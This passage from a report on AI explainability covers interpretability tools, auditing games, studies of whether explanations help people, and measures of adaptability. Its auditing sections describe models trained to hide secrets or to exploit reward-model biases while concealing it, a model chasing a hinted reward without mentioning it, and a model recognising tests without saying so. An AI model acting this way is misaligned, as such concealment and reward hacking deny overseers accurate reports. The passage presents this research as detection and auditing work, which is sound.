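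| Single feature for unknown names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |

The grammar features do well on every test, which shows that it is possible to get strong evidence that a model uses a feature. The two directions for unknown names have the same label but opposite results. In Llama, the direction can almost produce the behaviour by itself, yet removing it has little effect. Other parts of the model may carry the same information or compensate for the loss, so a low removal score doesn't prove that a model ignores what was removed.

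### Describing activations in words

The methods so far produce numbers, directions and graphs that somebody has to interpret. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, which they call oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations. They insert the activations into the oracle's prompt in place of some of the tokens, then ask a question, such as whether a statement is true. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some examples come from conversations in which a developer had instructed the model to behave in a certain way, and the oracle has to work out what that behavior was.

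An oracle can also be wrong without any sign of doubt. *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes one that gave a made-up reason for a model's behaviour, and reports that rewording the question moved scores by up to 10%. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) repeats a warning that oracles often answer when their confidence is low. Extra training on activations that contain hidden information doesn't necessarily help, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that it can leave an oracle unable to report particular concepts.

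The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues need neither questions nor known answers. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the reconstruction. This is the first term of the sparse autoencoder's formula, with a passage of text in place of the list of features. The finished systems accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

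The formula does not require the descriptions to be true. They made false statements about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training. Statements were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens.

To test a description causally, the researchers edit it, reconstruct activations from both versions, and steer the model with the difference between those activations. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but the prompt contained a clue that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd answers much more common. The edit didn't mention any particular answer, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward and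 didn't just make a particular word more likely. But this is still steering, so the result is evidence that the edit can control the model's answers.

Evidence from outside the model can sometimes confirm a description. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions indicated that it had represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not.

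### Are single neurons already readable?

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed unreadable. A neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons.

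In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of it. Cammarata argued that the cat and car neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline, and that other neurons develop related offshoots during training. One such neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself".

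Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project started by Cammarata found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used a different model, GPT-2 XL, and a different measure. The comparison is fairer within GPT-2 XL, where Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata later found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons.

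*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, another model could tell passages that activated them from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is a fairly easy comparison, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

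*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The connection is visible in the neuron's output, where it promotes the word "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

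Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron with a harmless meaning could do something quite different when combined with others.

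Cammarata also says that the 90% figure depends on the chosen thresholds, so part of the dispute is about what counts as one concept. The tests of neurons' effects are better evidence that the earlier view was too pessimistic. Even so, a lender probably couldn't explain a refusal by pointing to one "postcode neuron", because Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get even a single fact wrong.

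### Do models represent moral considerations?

Moral foundations theory, from psychology, holds that people's moral judgments draw on several distinct concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for these five concerns in 14 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and half were versions trained further to follow instructions.

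The researchers calculated a direction for each moral concern from about 200 short scenarios, then used it to score Reddit posts that people had labelled by concern. They could decode all five concerns in all seven base models, so the models had learned them from ordinary text. The separation was sometimes weak. The researchers required at least a 55% chance that a relevant post would score higher than a comparison post, when guessing would give 50%. Sparse autoencoders split some concerns into narrower features, such as physical suffering and emotional distress within the concern of care.

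Yu and colleagues then steered the models while they answered a standard questionnaire about moral values. The answers shifted steadily with the strength of the steering in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. For example, steering towards care increased agreement with statements about care, and steering away reduced it. The ten features closest to each direction worked at least as well as the direction itself in 17 of 20 comparisons. Steering also shifted answers about political ideology.

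Changing these representations therefore changes the moral views a model expresses. Yu and colleagues call this a causal connection, but their main experiments tested steering and not removal, so by Che and Li's standard they established control but not use. Steering a model towards care might only make it agree with statements that sound caring. To test use, researchers would take two matched cases, one fair and one unfair, swap their activation values along the fairness direction, and check whether the model's verdicts changed too. A questionnaire also can't show whether a model considers fairness when it assesses a loan.

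The evidence about harmful requests is somewhat stronger. Earlier researchers had found a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and controls whether a model refuses. As a check on their own tests, Che and Li fitted a similar direction and set the value along it to the average for prompts that the model refuses. This raised refusals by 29 percentage points without using unnatural values. Removing the direction at the same place lowered refusals by only 6 points, but removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. The model clearly uses this direction, though the direction may represent the decision to refuse rather than the harm that justifies refusing.

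Models also represent facts about people that raise moral questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their descriptions include users' gender and occupation when the model can infer them from context. In a credit decision, an applicant's inferred gender could matter more than any abstract idea of fairness.

### Finding what somebody has hidden

Researchers test these methods with auditing games. One team trains a model to have a secret or an unusual goal, and an auditor, either another person or an AI agent, has to discover it. The team knows the answer, so it can measure the auditor's success.

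Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on three kinds of secret from an earlier study. Some models hinted at a word they had learned never to say, others tailored their answers to the user's gender while denying that they knew it, and others followed coded instructions without revealing them. The oracles named the secret word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internals, and identified the coded instructions in 59%, compared with 52%. On one of the three tasks, a method that needed no internal access did better than the oracles. The best such method was to start a sentence like "The secret is..." in the user's message and let the model finish it.

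Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a harder game, in which a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku had a planted objective. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the study listed this as something reward models prefer. To win, an AI agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

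Agents with natural language autoencoders could do this without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. However, agents that could search only the early training data often found the fake study almost immediately, and the autoencoders gave them no further advantage. The autoencoders mainly helped agents connect a bias to the objective behind it, and didn't help them find many more of the individual biases.

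Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that comparing a model's neurons before and after extra training also helps an auditor find hidden behaviour. They examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

A planted secret may be easier to find than a trait that emerges by accident, so success in a game doesn't show how much an auditor would miss in an ordinary model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one trait that nobody had planted by checking whether Claude Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated this in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned it in writing. The researchers had no known answer to check against, but the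 signs became less common when they made prompts more realistic, as one would expect.

### Checking an account on somebody's behalf

An expert might report that patching a direction at layer 15 removes 60% of the difference in refusals. The refused applicant needs to know that the model inferred their gender and that this made a refusal more likely. Even if the finding were explained clearly, the applicant couldn't check it, because they have neither access to the model nor the expertise to test it.

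They could still benefit if an independent auditor checked the lender's explanation for them, much as patients rely on a laboratory to analyse their blood. The check could work like this:

1. The lender gives the applicant its reasons in plain language and lists factors that it says played no part, such as gender.
2. The auditor looks for representations of both in the version of the model that made the decision.
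3. The auditor patches in natural values from matched applications and records whether the decision changes.
4. The applicant receives the result, along with how often the same method finds reasons that researchers have planted in test models.

Developers already investigate some failures in a similar way. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully understanding models to more immediate safety work, including finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and explaining them to the public. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text may reveal less. These investigations concern serious incidents, and nobody has shown that the methods are cheap or reliable enough for routine credit decisions.

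Such a check would be better at confirming an influence than at ruling one out. If changing the gender representation within its natural range reverses a refusal, that is good evidence that gender mattered. If nothing changes, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Che and Li cite work by Cui and colleagues, who suppressed a behaviour through particular features and then restored it while those features stayed fixed. An auditor who sees no change could therefore report no sign that gender affected the decision, but shouldn't certify that it had no effect.

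Rerunning the model without the postcode flag would be simpler and easier to explain than the internal check. The internal check is more useful for inferred characteristics, which may be spread across an applicant's whole file. It also differs from the confidential approval that Hayes and colleagues would sometimes accept, because the applicant would receive the lender's reasons and could dispute them. The auditor would confirm only whether those reasons were the real ones.

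## How is it tested whether an explanation helps people?

An auditor can confirm that a lender gave its real reasons, but the applicant may still not understand them or know what to do next. Researchers test whether an explanation helps by giving it to people and measuring what those people can do afterwards.

### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed three levels of evaluation:

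- Application-grounded tests involve real users and real tasks. A lender could give explanations to loan officers who review actual refusals, and count the mistakes they catch.
- Human-grounded tests involve people and simplified tasks. Volunteers could read invented applications and predict which ones the system would approve.
- Functionally grounded tests involve no people. They measure a proxy, such as the number of rules in a model or the result of a deletion test.

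Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence because they measure the result an explanation is meant to produce. But they are slow and expensive, and an explanation that helps loan officers may not help doctors. Simplified tasks are cheaper and easier to control, but a volunteer has less reason to read carefully than somebody who needs the loan. Functional tests use a proxy instead of human participants, so they can compare thousands of explanations quickly. Their results are evidence about human understanding only if earlier experiments have linked the proxy to it.

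*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language processing, notes that researchers in that field rarely run application-grounded tests. Most of the evidence comes from simplified tasks.

### Predicting the system's next decision

Simulatability tests ask people to predict a system's outputs. The usual measure is

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

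Suppose loan officers correctly predict 14 of an AI system's 20 decisions without explanations and 17 of 20 with them. Their accuracy rises by 15 percentage points, from 70% to 85%. The test has to measure this gain because people can often guess a decision from the application alone. If officers could already predict 9 of 10 decisions without explanations, requiring them to reach that accuracy with explanations would show little about whether the explanations help.

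In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new case. In counterfactual simulation, they see a case, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed version of the case. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally suggested asking people what change to the case would produce a desired output, but predictions are easier to score.

The counterfactual version of the test can expose problems with an otherwise correct explanation. Suppose a loan officer reads that missed payments took 12 points off a refused applicant's score and the postcode took off 8. These are the Shapley values relative to a clean record. The applicant scored 40, so the officer would add back 8, get 48, and predict a refusal even without the postcode flag. But the score would be 52, and the lender would approve the loan. A list of the actual deductions, including the extra 8 points for having both missed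 payments and a flagged postcode, would lead the officer to the right prediction.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether five explanation methods helped 32 students predict models' outputs. The students had all taken computer science or statistics. In the forward test, they made predictions for cases they hadn't seen explained, so the explanations couldn't give away the answers. The researchers also balanced cases the model got right with cases it got wrong, so students couldn't succeed just by working out the true answer. LIME raised students' accuracy by 11 percentage points, from about 71%, for a model that predicted people's incomes. No method clearly helped with a model that classified film reviews.

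### Predicting language models

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied counterfactual simulation to explanations written by language models. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched such expectations about 80% of the time on tasks with two possible answers, where guessing would give 50%. The match rate did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make their answers more consistent with those explanations.

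In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The study was small and the gain in accuracy could be due to chance, but the participants felt much more certain than their results justified.

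Many researchers save time by having language models read the explanations instead of people. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved a weaker model's predictions by about 30 points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. So tests with models can't replace tests with people, though they can help researchers choose which explanations to test. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) proposes simulated users for this purpose and checks them against human studies.

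The largest recent studies rely on model readers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients whose records differed in one or two details. The explanations improved other models' predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 points. Since a high starting accuracy leaves less room to improve, Mayne and colleagues also calculated

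normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the loan officers above, this is 0.15/0.30, or half of the possible improvement. For the 18 models, it was between 11% and 37%. About 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was avoiding active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which is an active measure.

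In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used the same approach to test tools that read a model's activations. They looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use, edited the prompts and measured the effects. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters. Another model had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders didn't improve its predictions, although all three had helped in auditing games. The tools' outputs usually described both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them.

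### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Predicting what a system will do is different from recognising when it is wrong. Tests of appropriate reliance give people a mixture of correct and incorrect advice, then measure how often they accept the correct advice and reject the rest. Accepting incorrect advice is called over-reliance. If the AI is right 75% of the time and people choose between two answers,

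accuracy = 0.75 × share of correct advice accepted + 0.25 × share of wrong advice rejected

An explanation can therefore improve overall accuracy just by making people agree with the AI more often.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Their overall accuracy rose from about 62% to 65%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all of the AI's advice.

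Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. When the two agreed, these participants rejected 25.0% of wrong advice, while those who saw only the combined result rejected 37.5%. Yet the AI was no more accurate when its assessments agreed. A loan officer could make the same mistake by treating several reasons for a refusal as independent confirmation of it.

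Explanations can also make human review less effective. In the online study *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated six job applicants using their CVs and a system's scores. Three of the scores were 40% too low. Explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate, but when the scores were too low, people who saw explanations gave ratings closer to them than people who did not. An applicant who asks for a human to reconsider a decision could be worse off if the reviewer first reads a persuasive explanation of it.

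Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested language-model explanations with 208 people who had to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, and a control group saw only a restatement of the verdict and its certainty. Participants rated the explanations as more helpful than the restatement (3.80 and 3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.32), but the explanations didn't significantly change how often people used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Fewer people opened all the evidence when they saw explanations (55% and 57%, compared with 83% in the control group).

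These results fit the wider literature. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found AI advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further.

### When explanations do help

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the effect of an explanation depends on the task. They first gave 27 people difficult visual puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but made people more confident.

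On logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, explanations written by ChatGPT-5 helped considerably:

| | AI's answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct answers | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Corrected wrong answers | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |

The AI was right 60% of the time, so people with explanations did better than the AI alone. Each group had only 20 people, and the paper reports identical test statistics for two different outcomes, which is probably a mistake. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but another team should repeat the experiment.

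The contrast probably arises because readers can check a written argument against a logic question. Mishra and colleagues cite work by Fok and Weld suggesting that explanations are most useful when people can use them to verify an answer. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations increased reliance on language models, while sources helped people reject incorrect answers. For the refused applicant, "you missed payments in March and June" would be more useful than "missed payments lowered your score", because they could check the dates against their bank statements.

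### Empty explanations and satisfaction ratings

An explanation can persuade people even when it gives them no information. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was only "because I have to make copies".

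*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) compared empty and real explanations in a nutrition app. Ten people saw empty explanations such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", ten saw real ones, and ten saw none. The two groups that saw explanations reported similar trust. When the app recommended a salad for somebody who disliked salad, four people in each of these two groups chose it, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

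The groups were too small for a firm conclusion, and there is also evidence for the opposite. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether Eurovision songs had won or lost. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. Participants tended to rely on their own intuition, which may be easier with songs than with an unfamiliar diet plan.

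People may also respond to the mere idea of AI. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* describes two experiments, with 369 and 100 people, in which participants expected to do better at word puzzles when they believed an AI was helping them, although no AI was involved.

Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether people are responding to the content or just to the presence of an explanation. The control group in Warren and colleagues' study received something similar to an empty explanation, a restated verdict, and rated it 3.32 out of 5 for helpfulness. A similar score for a provider's own explanations would therefore be very weak evidence that they help people.

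*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its usefulness and its faithfulness. Satisfaction ratings mainly measure plausibility. Hase and Bansal found that students' ratings didn't predict how much explanations helped them in the counterfactual test. Ratings also depend on the decision being explained. Warren and colleagues' participants rated the usefulness of explanations 5.30 out of 7 when the AI was right and 4.56 when it was wrong. Refused applicants may also give a good letter a low rating because they wanted the loan.

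Applicants also can't judge what a letter leaves out. If it mentions only the missed payments, they may be satisfied because they don't know about the postcode. Conversely, *Is That Clear?* notes that measures that make people think harder can reduce over-reliance but get worse ratings. Low ratings and complaints can still help a lender find confusing wording.

### What do laypeople understand?

In comprehension tests, people have to use what they have learned. In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) studied how 30 people understood an Austrian system for scoring job-seekers. Some of the participants were people whom such a system might affect. The public employment service had planned to use the system to sort people by their chances of finding work, but never put it into regular use. Participants learned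 about it through text, conversation or an interactive display, then completed tasks and explained the system in their own words.

The researchers looked for six signs of understanding from educational theory: explaining the system, interpreting it, applying the knowledge, taking different perspectives, empathising with others and reflecting on one's own assumptions. Participants could discuss whether the system was fair, but the detail and quality of their arguments varied with their understanding. The study can't show how common each kind of understanding is, but it suggests better questions than asking people to repeat an explanation. For example, the lender could ask the refused applicant what would happen to a neighbour with no missed payments. The correct answer is that the neighbour would score 56 and get the loan.

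Self-rated understanding can be misleading. In Eiband and colleagues' experiment, eight of the ten people given empty explanations agreed that they understood how the algorithm processed the data and produced its results, compared with six of the ten given real explanations and two of the ten given none. A comprehension study should therefore ask people how well they think they understand, test their actual understanding, and report both results.

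A test should also include people who know little about the subject. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker Apps* (2022) found that explanations had little effect on trust when people already knew about the disease, and that the type of explanation mattered more when they didn't. Similarly, testing a loan explanation on people who have borrowed before might miss problems that a first-time borrower would have.

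### Which outcome matters to the applicant?

Affected people mainly need to know how changing the inputs would change the output, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) of work by Zhou and Danks. This would help the refused applicant decide what to do, but the applicant also needs to know whether the lender used the right information and how to object if it didn't. A lender could test separately whether an explanation meets each of these needs.

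| Outcome | Test for a refused applicant | What the experiments above measured |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Explain the refusal and predict the effect of a change | Often measured, mostly with volunteers |
| Finding an error | Notice a payment wrongly recorded as missed | Measured for people checking AI advice, but not for people checking decisions about themselves |
| Taking useful steps | Follow the advice, reapply and get a better decision | Not measured |
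| Successful challenge | Get a wrong refusal overturned | Not measured |

Measuring the last two outcomes requires real decisions and months of follow-up, which is partly why simplified experiments leave them out. They would also make the most practical difference to the applicant. Good comprehension results don't guarantee them, because an applicant can fully understand a refusal and still have no time to dispute it.

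A lender could run a trial by randomly sending refused applicants different letters, one of them with only an empty explanation. It shouldn't treat fewer complaints as a success, since an empty explanation might persuade people to accept a wrong decision. The share of challenges that succeed can mislead as well. Suppose each letter goes to 1,000 refused applicants, and the lender has wrongly refused 100 of them (the results are invented):

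| | Challenges | Successful challenges | Success rate | Wrong refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty letter | 50 | 30 | 60% | 30 of 100 |
| Detailed letter | 200 | 70 | 35% | 70 of 100 |

A higher share of challenges succeed with the empty letter, but the detailed letter leads to more than twice as many corrected mistakes. It also leads to 130 unsuccessful challenges instead of 20, and these take up the lender's and applicants' time. To find out how many refusals were wrong, the lender would need an independent reviewer to examine a random sample of them, including refusals that nobody challenged.

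## What does adaptability mean, and how is it measured?

A lender that checks a random sample of its refusals every year may find more mistakes than the year before, even if nobody has changed the scoring system. The cause may be distribution shift, such as changes in wages, prices and neighbourhoods since developers built the system. An adaptable system copes with such changes. Lawmakers and standards bodies use several related words for this ability, some of them only to describe AI systems and not to set requirements.

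### Adaptiveness in the AI Act and the OECD definition

*Article 3* of the AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe adaptiveness as self-learning that changes a system's behaviour while it is in use, so the same input may later produce a different result. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. A credit model that stopped learning before its launch can still be an AI system, so a provider can't avoid the Act just by freezing the model's parameters.

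The OECD has a similar definition, which says that AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". Member countries approved the revised definition in November 2023 (OECD, 2024). The OECD's examples of adaptiveness include recommender systems that adjust to individual preferences and voice recognition that adjusts to a user's voice.

Neither definition treats adaptiveness as a merit, and elsewhere the AI Act treats it partly as a danger. Under Article 15, providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after launch must design them to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the data they later learn from.

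### Adaptability as a quality

ISO/IEC 25059 (2023), a quality model for AI systems, lists "functional adaptability" among the qualities an organisation can specify and evaluate. By the standard's definition, a system has more of this quality the better it learns from data or from the outcomes of its earlier actions, and applies those lessons when it makes new predictions. A system that switches between ready-made models when its environment changes also counts, even if it doesn't learn continuously.

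ISO/IEC warns that functional adaptability can't be measured on a simple scale from bad to good. A system that learns from its own uncertain decisions may reinforce them and make bad outcomes more likely. For example, a lender that refuses everyone from a flagged postcode never finds out which of them would have repaid. A model that learns only from approved loans then gets no evidence against the flag, however often it is retrained.

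The companion guidance from ISO/IEC (2024) comes closest to a demand. An AI system "should" be able to adjust when the data it receives in use change, whether through continuous learning or an automated process for retraining. The organisation should also build a feedback loop with four functions:

1. Monitor the system and its environment.
2. Analyse whether the system needs to adapt.
3. Plan the change.
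4. Execute it.

The guidance sets no thresholds because they depend on the system, and it uses "should" for recommendations. ISO is preparing a replacement that will include quality measures.

A second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 is also being drafted. Voting on the draft closed in March 2026, and the European version, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, is planned for publication in July 2027. Until then the 2023 edition remains current. The draft has a separate term for each sense of adaptability. It keeps the definition of "functional adaptability", which covers systems that learn, and lists "modifiability" under maintainability for systems that people can change. For systems that fit their users' needs, it adds "customizability", the degree to which an AI service can be customised at users' request.

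### Who would want adaptability required?

A deployer has the most direct interest in adaptability, since it loses money when a model becomes outdated. Its contract could require the provider to restore accuracy within a set time after a drop. The refused applicant just wants the lender to correct an outdated postcode flag, whether an algorithm or a clerk does it.

Regulators have reasons to be cautious about self-learning in particular, because the system in use may no longer be the one they examined. They might prefer to require that people be able to correct a system quickly. Loan applicants also benefit from some stability, since advice about how to qualify may no longer apply if the rules change before they reapply.

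Requiring a result is therefore better than requiring a mechanism. A model that learns the wrong things could still satisfy the requirement "The system shall learn from new data". An auditor can check compliance with a requirement such as "If accuracy falls by 5 percentage points, the lender shall restore it within three months or stop using the system", and the lender can choose whether to retrain the model, replace it or correct a rule.

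### Four ways of coping with change

A robust system performs well under new conditions without changing. ISO/IEC lists robustness separately from functional adaptability, and defines robustness as the degree to which a system stays correct under any circumstances. Developers can make a system more robust by training it on more varied data, such as data from several regions and from both good and bad years. Robustness reduces the need to adapt, but a model can't be robust to every new condition.

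Language models can also learn from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. The lender could include ten corrected decisions from a new region and ask the model to assess the next application in the same way. The model's parameters don't change, and the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

Fine-tuning makes a more lasting change. Developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of new cases, which adjusts its parameters. This produces a new version of the model, and its behaviour can change even on cases unrelated to the new data.

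In continual learning, a model learns from a series of tasks or a steady stream of data. The main difficulty is that training on new cases can overwrite what the model learned from old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce this by mixing old cases into the new training data, or by penalising changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. Both remedies can slow new learning.

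### Measuring the drop and the recovery

The simplest measure of robustness is

drop under shift = accuracy on familiar data − accuracy on shifted data

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is a set of tests for distribution shift, drawn from real applications. In one test, a model learned to recognise tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals. It was right about 93% of the time on parts of those slides that it hadn't seen in training, but only about 70% of the time on slides from a new hospital. Testing it only at the original hospitals would have missed this drop in accuracy.

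Adaptability also depends on how quickly the system recovers. A tester can retrain it on increasing amounts of new data and record how much data it needs to come within, say, 1 point of its old accuracy. For an agent, the tester can count the steps it takes to succeed again.

Suppose a recession reduces the accuracy of the lender's model from 90% to 78%, and the model needs 2,000 new cases to get back to 89%. If the lender makes 400 loans a month and has to wait a year to see whether each borrower keeps up with the payments, it will take 17 months to collect 2,000 results. A model that learns efficiently from data can therefore still be slow to adapt. During those months, the lender may do better to let the model decide fewer cases on its own and have people review more.

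### Measuring transfer and forgetting

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced widely used measures of continual learning. A model learns *T* tasks one after another, and after each one the tester measures its accuracy on all *T* tasks. R(i, j) is the model's accuracy on task *j* after it has learned task *i*.

Backward transfer is the average effect of later learning on earlier tasks:

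backward transfer = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], for j = 1 to T − 1

Forward transfer is the average effect of earlier learning on tasks the model hasn't trained on yet:

forward transfer = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [R(j − 1, j) − b(j)], for j = 2 to T

Here b(j) is the accuracy of an untrained model on task *j*. Suppose the lender first trains its model on applicants from the north, then on applicants from the south (the results are invented):

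| Stage | Accuracy in the north | Accuracy in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% |
| After training on the north | 90% | 60% |
| After training on the south | 82% | 88% |

With two tasks, each sum has only one term. Backward transfer is 82 − 90 = −8 points, so the model has forgotten some of what it learned in the north. Forward transfer is 60 − 50 = +10 points, because some of what it learned there also applied in the south.

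If the lender reported only the average over both regions, which rises from 75% to 85%, the second round of training would look like a clear success. But in the north, the model now makes 80 more mistakes per 1,000 applications. This is a net figure, so it could mean that 100 decisions became wrong and 20 became right. A lender that wants to know whom an update harms therefore has to compare decisions case by case.

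A negative score can result from a useful correction as well as from harmful forgetting, because the formula assumes that the old test answers are still correct. If northern neighbourhoods have changed but the test cases haven't been updated, a model that rightly stops relying on an old postcode flag will appear to have forgotten something. The lender would need recent cases from the north to tell which had happened.

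### Learning an unfamiliar game

The measures above follow a model through repeated training. Other tests put a trained model in a situation it has never seen and measure how quickly it works out what to do. The best-known example is a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use a few keys and, in some games, click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by acting and watching what happens. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Most of the games are private, and the foundation deliberately made them different from the 25 public ones.

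The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who had also never seen the game. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the AI's number of actions,

level score = [min(1.15, h/a)]²

An AI that needs 20 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to the AI's actions heavily penalises trying things at random. Later levels count for more, and the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An AI that completes only the first three levels of a five-level game can score at most 40%.

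The foundation reports that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, so an individual might well fail at some of them.

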